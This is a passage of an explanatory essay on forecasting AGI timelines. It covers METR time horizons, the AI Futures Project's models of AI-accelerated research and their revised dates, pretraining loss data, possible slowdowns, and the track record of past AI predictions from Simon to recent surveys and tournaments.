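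Horizons also differ a lot between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and reports similar exponential growth from very different starting points. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

If the horizon for an ordinary ability, such as following a long video, is a hundredth of the software horizon and grows equally fast, it is 6.6 doublings behind. That is a lag of 27 months at four months per doubling, or 47 months at seven. Because minimal AGI depends on the weakest ordinary ability, its date would come from the slower or later trend, which nobody has measured nearly as well as the software trend.

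The comparison group also differs from typical adults, most of whom couldn't do METR's tasks at all. A model with a horizon of several hours is therefore already far beyond typical human performance in software, but its horizon doesn't measure whether it can learn an office job or judge distances in a photograph.

### Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

Extending a trend assumes that progress continues at its present rate, but that rate should rise if AI takes over part of the work of improving AI. Suppose a milestone is 24 months away at the historical pace. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast, the milestone is 14 months away. If research then speeds up to three times the historical pace at the halfway point, the total falls to 11 months.

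The AI Futures Project has built a detailed model of this feedback. It first simulates AI taking over coding, then the judgement needed to choose good experiments, which researchers call research taste. Its main milestones are:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human ones working without AI |
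| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

These milestones all differ from typical human performance. An Automated Coder could arrive well before minimal AGI, since it might lack many ordinary abilities. Top-Expert-Dominating AI would have nearly all of those abilities, so in this model minimal AGI should arrive by the time it does, or soon after.

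The model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how good AI had to be to qualify as an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that they had become dissatisfied with this method because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added that people disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially, and that the answer can change the forecast date enormously.

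They kept time horizons as one input but added two others, the revenue of the leading AI company and "coding uplift", which they preferred. Uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they assume that the amount above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

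Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19/1) = 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028.

The present uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees estimated theirs at 4 on average in April 2026, but an earlier METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. The formula gives September 2027 with a starting uplift of 4, and May 2029 with 1.2.

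### How the model's dates have moved

Eli Lifland's forecast moved later, then earlier. When "AI 2027" came out in 2025, his median date for a superhuman coder was 2030. After the project rebuilt its model in December 2025, his median for an Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone, was early 2032. Both forecasters then moved their dates earlier three times.

| Date | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
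|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder: 50% by late 2029 | Automated Coder: 50% by early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: 50% by mid-2028 | Automated Coder: 50% by mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier; Superhuman AI Researcher: 50% before 2029 | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher: likely in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April revision. Newly tested models had stayed on the faster trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him enough to reduce the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That second change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, so roughly a third of his revision came from a new opinion about what the milestone requires.

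The November revision was much larger and depended mainly on one report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article on the revision, METR found that the combined benchmark score of Anthropic's models had risen about 29 points a year since October 2025, 1.9 times as fast as the earlier rate of about 15. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. By that estimate, AI made progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times as fast.

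Lifland and colleagues had not expected such a large speed-up. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of one that large by November. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the speed-up, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. Adding METR's lower figure for May, 1.2, made the date later because it implied that the speed-up had been growing more slowly. They also tried several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

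These estimates agree fairly closely, but they are not independent. Several use METR's figure for Anthropic or Anthropic's own data on how much work AI does. METR found that scores had risen between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast as before, depending on how hard it assumed the benchmarks were. With the same 80% share, the AI-driven speed-up would be between 1.08, which is hardly noticeable, and 2.5. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't tell which figure is best.

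There is another explanation for the faster progress. After METR's report, nostalgebraist (2024) argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, that OpenAI's models had also begun improving about twice as fast in 2024. AI coding agents weren't good enough yet to have caused that. The likely cause was large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes, and Anthropic may have made the same jump a year later.

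If that is right, Anthropic's score should keep rising at about 29 points a year, but if AI is increasingly speeding up the research, the rate should keep growing. One year of faster progress is too little evidence to tell which is true, and the answer accounts for most of the difference between a forecast of 2027 and one several years later.

### What the pretraining data show

The best new evidence of faster progress comes from OpenAI. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how well they learned to predict text in the first stage of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows a model the first three words and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The loss for that word is −ln(0.5) = 0.69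 if the probability was 50%, and 1.39 if it was 25%. The pretraining loss is the average over a large text, and a lower loss means better predictions.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the results for 13 models on OpenAI code that the company had kept out of their training. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability a model gave to the right answer grew by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

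The loss may have fallen faster partly because OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the delayed improvements then arrived at once. Over the whole period the loss fell by roughly 0.047 a year, about twice the earlier rate. If gw is right, the long-run pace may be closer to this lower rate, and the sevenfold figure will not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses.

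GPT-5.2 was still far more capable, largely because of later stages of training that the loss doesn't measure. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a similar example. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

The reverse also seems to be true. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indexes combining many benchmarks show no rise in ability as sudden as the fall in loss. To explain this, METR hypothesizes that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

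A more general problem is that a one-point gain on one of these scales doesn't always mean the same gain in ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has equal steps, whereas one more degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat. A loss that falls seven times as fast therefore doesn't mean that ability is growing seven times as fast. The data are good evidence that pretraining is still producing improvements, which many people had doubted, but they don't show when a model will be able to learn an office job.

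### What could slow progress down

An exponential trend can continue only if its inputs also grow exponentially. If a trend depends on tripling computing power every year, after five years it needs 243 times as much, plus the chips, electricity and money to run it. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected growth in both training compute and the number of human researchers to slow, before counting any help from AI.

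Reinforcement learning may also be running into a limit. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after METR's January update, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, but predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027. A company that uses only 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold by moving resources from elsewhere, but once the share reaches 50%, it can only double the amount this way. Any further growth has to come from more total computing power or better methods. AI could help to find those methods, so this argument is weaker if the feedback that Lifland and colleagues describe is real.

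Companies or governments might also slow AI down on purpose. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses partly to help AI companies agree on common limits. Under this proposal, companies would not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's curve in response and also supports shared measures. Kaplan warns, however, that a limit on loss alone could encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning.

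The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows progress. A reader who wants an overall probability has to include the chance of a slowdown. For example, if someone gives a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% = 42%.

The most important doubt about forecasts of typical human performance is whether progress on tasks that a computer can check will carry over to tasks it can't. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, argued in November 2026 that the gap between the two kinds of task is growing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but cautions that other abilities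 may not have sped up in the same way.

METR's November tests included tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI tests for METR, but its staff didn't find any of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised but said much more work was needed to understand the gap.

Two kinds of task are not enough to show that AI is stuck. Designing a useful test for METR is also much harder than most office work, and a typical person couldn't do it either. The MIT ratings are some evidence that AI isn't stuck, since they show steady improvement on open-ended written tasks from ordinary jobs, although those tasks were short and self-contained. But if AI can learn ordinary judgement only from answers that a computer can check, even a correct extrapolation of software horizons would give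 a date for minimal AGI that is too early.

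## How have earlier forecasts turned out?

From the 1950s onwards, predicted dates for human-level AI were usually much too early. Since about 2022, forecasters have more often expected particular AI abilities to arrive later than they did.

### Early forecasts of general ability

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be "the world's chess champion", if it was allowed to compete, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first won the world chess title in 1997, 39 years after the prediction, according to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website.

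Simon made a much broader forecast in 1965, when he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Taken literally, this includes plumbing and surgery, so it resembles full automation of labour, which researchers in 2023 gave a 50% chance of happening by 2116.

The early forecast that most closely describes typical human performance is also the least certain to be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky reportedly denied having said it, but according to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, he had made another optimistic forecast in 1967, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

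The roboticist Hans Moravec reasoned more like today's forecasters. In 1988 he extrapolated the growth of computing power and concluded that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. The hardware improved about as he expected, but computers didn't have those abilities by then. Legg's argument also began with computing power, so it could have failed in the same way if he had been wrong about algorithms or data.

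I. J. Good was more careful than Simon. He wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would more likely than not exist before 2000.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists and that it was "completely obvious" deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, because the number of radiologists in the US rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

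The number of radiologists is a poor test of Hinton's forecast about performance. Even if a program read every scan better than any radiologist, hospitals might still need people to carry out procedures and discuss results with other doctors. Cheaper readings might also lead doctors to order more scans. Hinton was probably wrong about performance as well, since radiologists were still using AI as an aid years after his deadline. His advice was bad in any case, because a student who followed it would have stayed out of a profession that is short of staff.

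### Were experts any better than other people?

People remember the most striking forecasts, so famous quotations don't show how forecasters did as a group. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Forecasters most often expected it 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and from earlier predictions that had already proved wrong.

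A date about 20 years away is convenient for a forecaster because it is close enough to interest people but far enough away that few will remember to check. Legg's 2009 forecast fits this pattern, since its most likely year was 16 years away, but he kept roughly the same date as time passed.

The 2012 study compared the dates that experts and non-experts predicted. Nobody could yet have measured the accuracy of a prediction for 2030, but Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, an article about a later survey, describes the study as showing that experts' long-term predictions were no more accurate than public opinion.

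The comparison between experts and non-experts was also mistaken. Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column of their spreadsheet, and they agreed. The column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. The tendency to predict AI in 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that column, so the correction doesn't affect it. But the study is no longer evidence on whether experts' predictions differ from anyone else's.

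Some forecasts, such as those of Legg and Hassabis, put AGI only a few years away. They can't be dismissed as another example of the 15-to-25-year pattern, but they are uncomfortably close to the three to eight years attributed to Minsky.

### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts of particular AI abilities are easier to score. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams for four months and tried to persuade one another. They last revised their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

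The outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions are now known. Among them are four on AI, for which Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
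| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes were closer to one large surprise than four separate ones, because better language models raised all of these scores. If the outcomes had been independent, multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four at about one in 32,000, and multiplying the experts' would put it at about one in 500.

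The superforecasters and experts weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would be removing from the air.

The forecasters' written arguments suggest one reason for their error on AI. Rose Hadshar, who summarized the arguments in a post written with the institute, quotes a team whose members disagreed about whether to project from recent models or take the long view. Those who took the long view pointed out that people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for some 75 years and had overlooked the difficulties. Forecasters had learned caution from the failures of Simon and others, but they were too cautious on the four questions above. Projecting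 from recent progress would have been more accurate on those questions.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still didn't beat extending the current trend.

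### Predictions for the end of 2025

In 2023, Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, published a list of things he thought neural networks would more likely than not be able to do by the end of 2025. He expected most of them within two years, but allowed two and three-quarter years because other people might apply different standards.

Ngo predicted that AI would beat any human at any computer task that a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. The nearest test is OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks such as updating a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that computer science students who hadn't seen the tasks or the software before completed 72.4% of them, typically in about two minutes each. The best AI system at the end of 2025 completed 72.6%. It matched the average student but still failed more than a quarter of the tasks, so Ngo's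 prediction was too optimistic.

He also listed things that the best humans would still do better at the end of 2025, including proving new theorems, though he expected neural networks to have proved at least one by then. This was a good description of 2025, but AI progress made it outdated within a year. Many of his predictions are hard to score. For example, he predicted that AI would do better than most peer reviewers, but there is no agreed way to test this.

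Binksmith and colleagues collected forecasts for the same date that were much easier to check. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people answered their survey. The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = an expert's reference solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
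| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who consider computers and technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

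These forecasters forecast the benchmarks fairly well. Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. It helped that they were looking only a year ahead and that many of them followed AI closely. Most learned of the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI announced o3, with a reported score of 24%, while the survey was open. Binksmith and colleagues found that among people who answered before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was lower than the score o3 had already reached by the end of 2024. Later answers raised the overall median considerably, to 40%.

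The revenue forecast was the largest underestimate. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since the companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Epoch AI calculates that revenue grew about 4.8 times.

### A year-end forecast that lasted three weeks

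LEAP asked its panellists a similar question in a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Their median predictions for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges.

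The superforecasters' median implies one doubling about every seven months, because going from 1.5 to 3.5 hours takes 1.22 doublings and the panel had 255 days until the end of 2026. This is almost exactly METR's older trend, which was out of date, though the panellists may not have based their forecasts on it. At the faster rate METR had reported in January, a doubling every 131 days, the horizon would reach 5.8 hours by the end of the year.

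The forecast missed so quickly that the error looks larger than it was. Horizons rise in jumps when a company releases a much better model, and one jump can equal several months of expected growth. If no better model had appeared until December, a forecast of 3.5 hours would have been quite accurate.

The experts also expected the trend to slow sharply. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, although that horizon is only 1.2 doublings longer than the one they forecast for the end of 2026. Superforecasters expected it in 2028 and the public in 2037.

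Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel since August 2025, had predicted six hours by the end of 2026, with a range of about five to nine. When he reviewed his forecasts in October, this one seemed on track.

### How forecasters missed the progress in mathematics

Todd's forecast for mathematics was much less accurate. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. He expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. On both tests he had been more optimistic than most of the panel.

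Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, AI had started improving faster in 2024, but he often set his forecasts about halfway between the old and new trends in case the change didn't last. Second, he misjudged what steady progress looks like on a percentage scale. When a score rises from 2% to 4%, the odds of a right answer roughly double, from 1:49 to 1:24. Doubling the odds from a score of 10% raises it to about 18%, whereas adding two percentage points would raise it only to 12%. A benchmark on which AI scores near zero may therefore be only a few years from being solved.

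Forecasters did even worse on unsolved problems. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, the respondents' median date for AI to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054, about 29 years away. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. Formal validation of that solution could take several years, but by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

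LEAP's experts came closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030. Spread evenly over the years to 2040, though, the median expert's 60% would be only about 4% a year.

Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by December 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called his forecast "pure fantasy".

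Simon and Newell expected AI to prove an important new theorem by 1968, and the researchers surveyed in 2024 expected it to prove a great one in 2054. Forecasts of much the same ability have therefore been wrong by decades in both directions. The later error shouldn't change a forecast for minimal AGI very much, because almost nobody can solve a Millennium Prize Problem. But it is a reason to doubt anyone who is confident that an ability is decades away because AI can't yet do it at all.

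### Forecasts that were too fast

Some recent forecasts were too fast rather than too slow. The best documented of these is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025. It describes in detail how AI might progress from then until it becomes superintelligent, and gives figures that people can check.

When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025, they found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, the scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. But its revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion.

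The 65% depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results within each category first. Weighting every prediction equally gives 75%. Actual time horizons were slightly ahead of a central path from their model, but progressed at only 66% of the pace of the path they had originally published, which contained an error.

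In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues' new estimate was 70–90%. They had dropped some of the older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted. This may account for at least part of the improvement.

Some of the scenario's political and social predictions did worse than its technical ones. In the scenario, by mid-2026 the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects and the leading American company had much better security. Neither seems to have happened. The largest error was the predicted rise in public concern, because the survey that the scenario relied on showed no rise.

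"AI 2027" used the year its authors considered the single most likely, 2027, but their median forecasts were later. Actual progress should therefore usually be slower than in the scenario, so a pace of 70–90% is a fairly good result. The lag may also be disappearing. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. However, that estimate depends mainly on METR's very uncertain figure for a single company.

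The heads of AI companies have also been too optimistic. The AI Forecast Ledger lists three of their predictions for 2025 as misses. Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code, Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human, and Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce. Todd suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, one should have expected it to take six to 18 months.

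Todd derived his rule from 18 months of short-term predictions, and nobody knows whether it holds for longer ones, such as their AGI forecasts. If it does, and the two to three years Hassabis predicted could take up to three times as long, the range becomes two to nine years, or about 2028 to 2035.

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on employment or total output by now. Todd, who expected AI to advance quickly, also wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while.

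Dwarkesh Patel has observed that AI becomes more impressive at the pace expected by people who forecast early dates, but more useful at the pace expected by people who forecast late ones. AI revenue grew faster than almost anyone predicted, and Epoch AI points out that it may be a counterexample. But revenue can multiply several times and still be tiny compared with the whole economy. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, about a third of one percent of US output.

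### Which forecasts people keep score of

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists only forecasts that failed or are still open. If a forecaster gives each of 100 predictions an 80% chance and 80 come true, her probabilities were well calibrated, but a list like this could show her 20 failures and none of her successes.

The AI Forecast Ledger reports that only one of the five forecasts it has settled came true. That forecast, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had backed in a bet, was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site says it looks for the "loudest" predictions, which are more likely than quiet ones to be extreme. Even if the site had picked its forecasts at random, five is so few that the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 72%.

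People also remember forecasts because they succeeded. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who didn't notice the date might take it for a slightly garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write "AI 2027", so he isn't a neutral judge. But others were impressed too, and OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote the 2021 scenario.

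If 100 people write scenarios and each has a 5% chance of getting most things right, about five will look far-sighted, and people will forget the other 95. Kokotajlo may well have unusual skill, but his 2021 scenario is weaker evidence of it than "AI 2027" is, because people were already watching him when he published "AI 2027".

Reviews can also be biased by their timing. A forecast for the end of 2026 can be proved too low as soon as AI passes the predicted level, but it can't be proved too high until the year ends. By October 2026, Todd's forecasts for mathematics had failed, but his forecast of $225 billion in revenue, which he suspected was too optimistic, was still open. Underestimates will therefore make up a larger share of the errors found by a review written in October than by one written in January, even if forecasters made equal numbers of errors in each direction.

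With AGI itself, the bias works the other way. If 1,000 people had predicted AGI over the past 60 years and it arrived in 2030, with half of them too early and half too late, their median forecast would be exactly right. But someone checking the record in 2026 would find that every forecast that had come due was too early, because AGI hadn't arrived and the later forecasts were still open. The long list of failures from Simon onwards shows that some people were far too confident, but it can't show that forecasters in general expect AGI too soon.

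### Does short-term accuracy say anything about AGI dates?

The 2022 tournament included forecasts of general ability, but the first of those deadlines is still years away. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median probability was 1%, and the experts' was 3%. Only five of the experts who answered were AI specialists, and their median was 9%. Another question was when a single AI system would pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person. Superforecasters said 2060 and experts said 2046.

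The superforecasters underestimated the benchmarks most, but this may be only weak evidence that their AGI dates are too late as well. The institute found almost no connection between participants' accuracy on the questions with known outcomes and their beliefs about long-term risks. Similarly, Epoch AI found in the survey for 2025 that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. The superforecasters' AGI dates may still be too late, particularly as they gave them before ChatGPT.

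One reason is that people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a founder of the AI company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031 at the time of the tweet Epoch AI cites about their disagreement, while Erdil has argued that AGI is several decades away. An important part of their disagreement is about how much high benchmark scores show about progress towards AGI, and both could predict the scores perfectly for years without settling that.

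Forecasts of general ability are also much less stable than forecasts of scores. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave about a 20% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2050. Hadshar reports that in a survey soon afterwards, the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The extra 20 years should have raised the probability, but the survey defined AGI more strictly, requiring cheap AI that could completely replace human labour or transform the economy just as deeply. The number of respondents may also have mattered, since only about 30 superforecasters answered the tournament question, compared with 78 in the survey.

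Of the forecasts with known results, the OSWorld one comes closest to testing typical human performance, because it involves ordinary computer tasks that a group of students had also tried. The median forecaster expected AI to finish 2025 about 12 percentage points behind the students, but it caught up. This is some evidence for earlier dates. But the tasks took a person only about two minutes each, and the forecast looked only one year ahead. A five-year forecast of minimal AGI also has to cover abilities such as learning a job over several months, and there are hardly any past forecasts of those abilities to check.

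## Why are these forecasts hard to check, and what would make them checkable?

AGI can first arrive only once, so no forecaster can build a track record of predicting it. Even if everybody agreed in January 2029 about whether minimal AGI existed, that one outcome would be fairly weak evidence of who had forecast well.

### What one outcome can show

Suppose Ann gives minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, Ben gives it 10%, and a reader initially trusts both forecasts equally. If it arrives by then, the reader should become 83% confident in Ann's forecast, because she gave that outcome five times the probability Ben did. If it doesn't, the reader should become only 64% confident in Ben's, because he gave that outcome 1.8 times the probability Ann did (90% against 50%).

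Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, where a lower score is better:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

| | Ann (50%) | Ben (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI by the end of 2028 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| No minimal AGI by then | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Ann can't expect a better score by exaggerating. If she believes 50% but announces 90%, she gets 0.01 if AGI arrives and 0.81 if it doesn't. Given her 50% belief, she should expect an average of 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by announcing 50%.

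Checking whether Ann is well calibrated takes many forecasts. If she is, about half of the events she gives a 50% chance should happen. Suppose she is slightly off, and 60% of them do. Out of 20 such events, about 12 would happen, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily see anywhere from 6 to 14. We would need about 200 events to have a four-in-five chance of noticing her error.

Ann could collect 200 results from other questions, but a good record on those may not carry over to AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organization RAND in 2026, makes the same point about going from short, precise questions to long, vague ones. It adds that nobody has data showing whether to give more weight to AI researchers, who know the subject, or to superforecasters, who know how to forecast.

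Even forecasters with excellent records on other subjects have struggled to predict AI progress. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, shortly before it did.

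### Tests that go out of date

The obvious way to avoid an argument about whether AGI has arrived is to name the tests in advance. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, did this on Metaculus. A single system has to pass four tests, which the question describes as easy for a typical college-educated person:

- hold a conversation well enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for programs that imitate people
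- solve Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, using pictures of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old Atari game, after less than 100 hours of play

Most of these tests have become poor measures of general ability. The mathematics test requires that a system have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, which was a sensible precaution against memorized answers in 2020. But companies now train models on huge amounts of text and rarely publish what is in it. A model that proves new theorems could therefore fail because it had seen too many exams, or nobody could show that it had passed. A judge in the conversation test might also identify a model by asking for something its developer has told it to refuse,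 and that refusal would reflect the company's policy rather than the model's ability.

*Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, counted three of the four tests as passed, all but the Atari game. However, he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the conversation test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, while the question requires a single system to pass all four. A newer model could presumably pass those three, but someone would still have to test it under the stated conditions.

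A forecast tied to these tests can be checkable and still be a poor forecast of AGI. The question was still open in late October 2025, when users' central estimate was 17 October 2027. Earlier, when someone set up a betting market on the same event, the estimate had been 18 October 2025. It slipped by two years even though AI improved a great deal in that time. One plausible reason is that progress on the remaining test depends on whether anyone bothers to train a modern model on a very old game.

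Metaculus also has a harder question about the "first general AI system", whose tests include assembling a model car. Some people already suspect that these tests are too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a play-money market on whether the system that passes them will deserve to be called AGI, stood at 76% for "too weak". Very few people had traded in it, so the figure means little. The market will also be settled in a familiar way, by whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system AGI.

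### People who think AGI is already here

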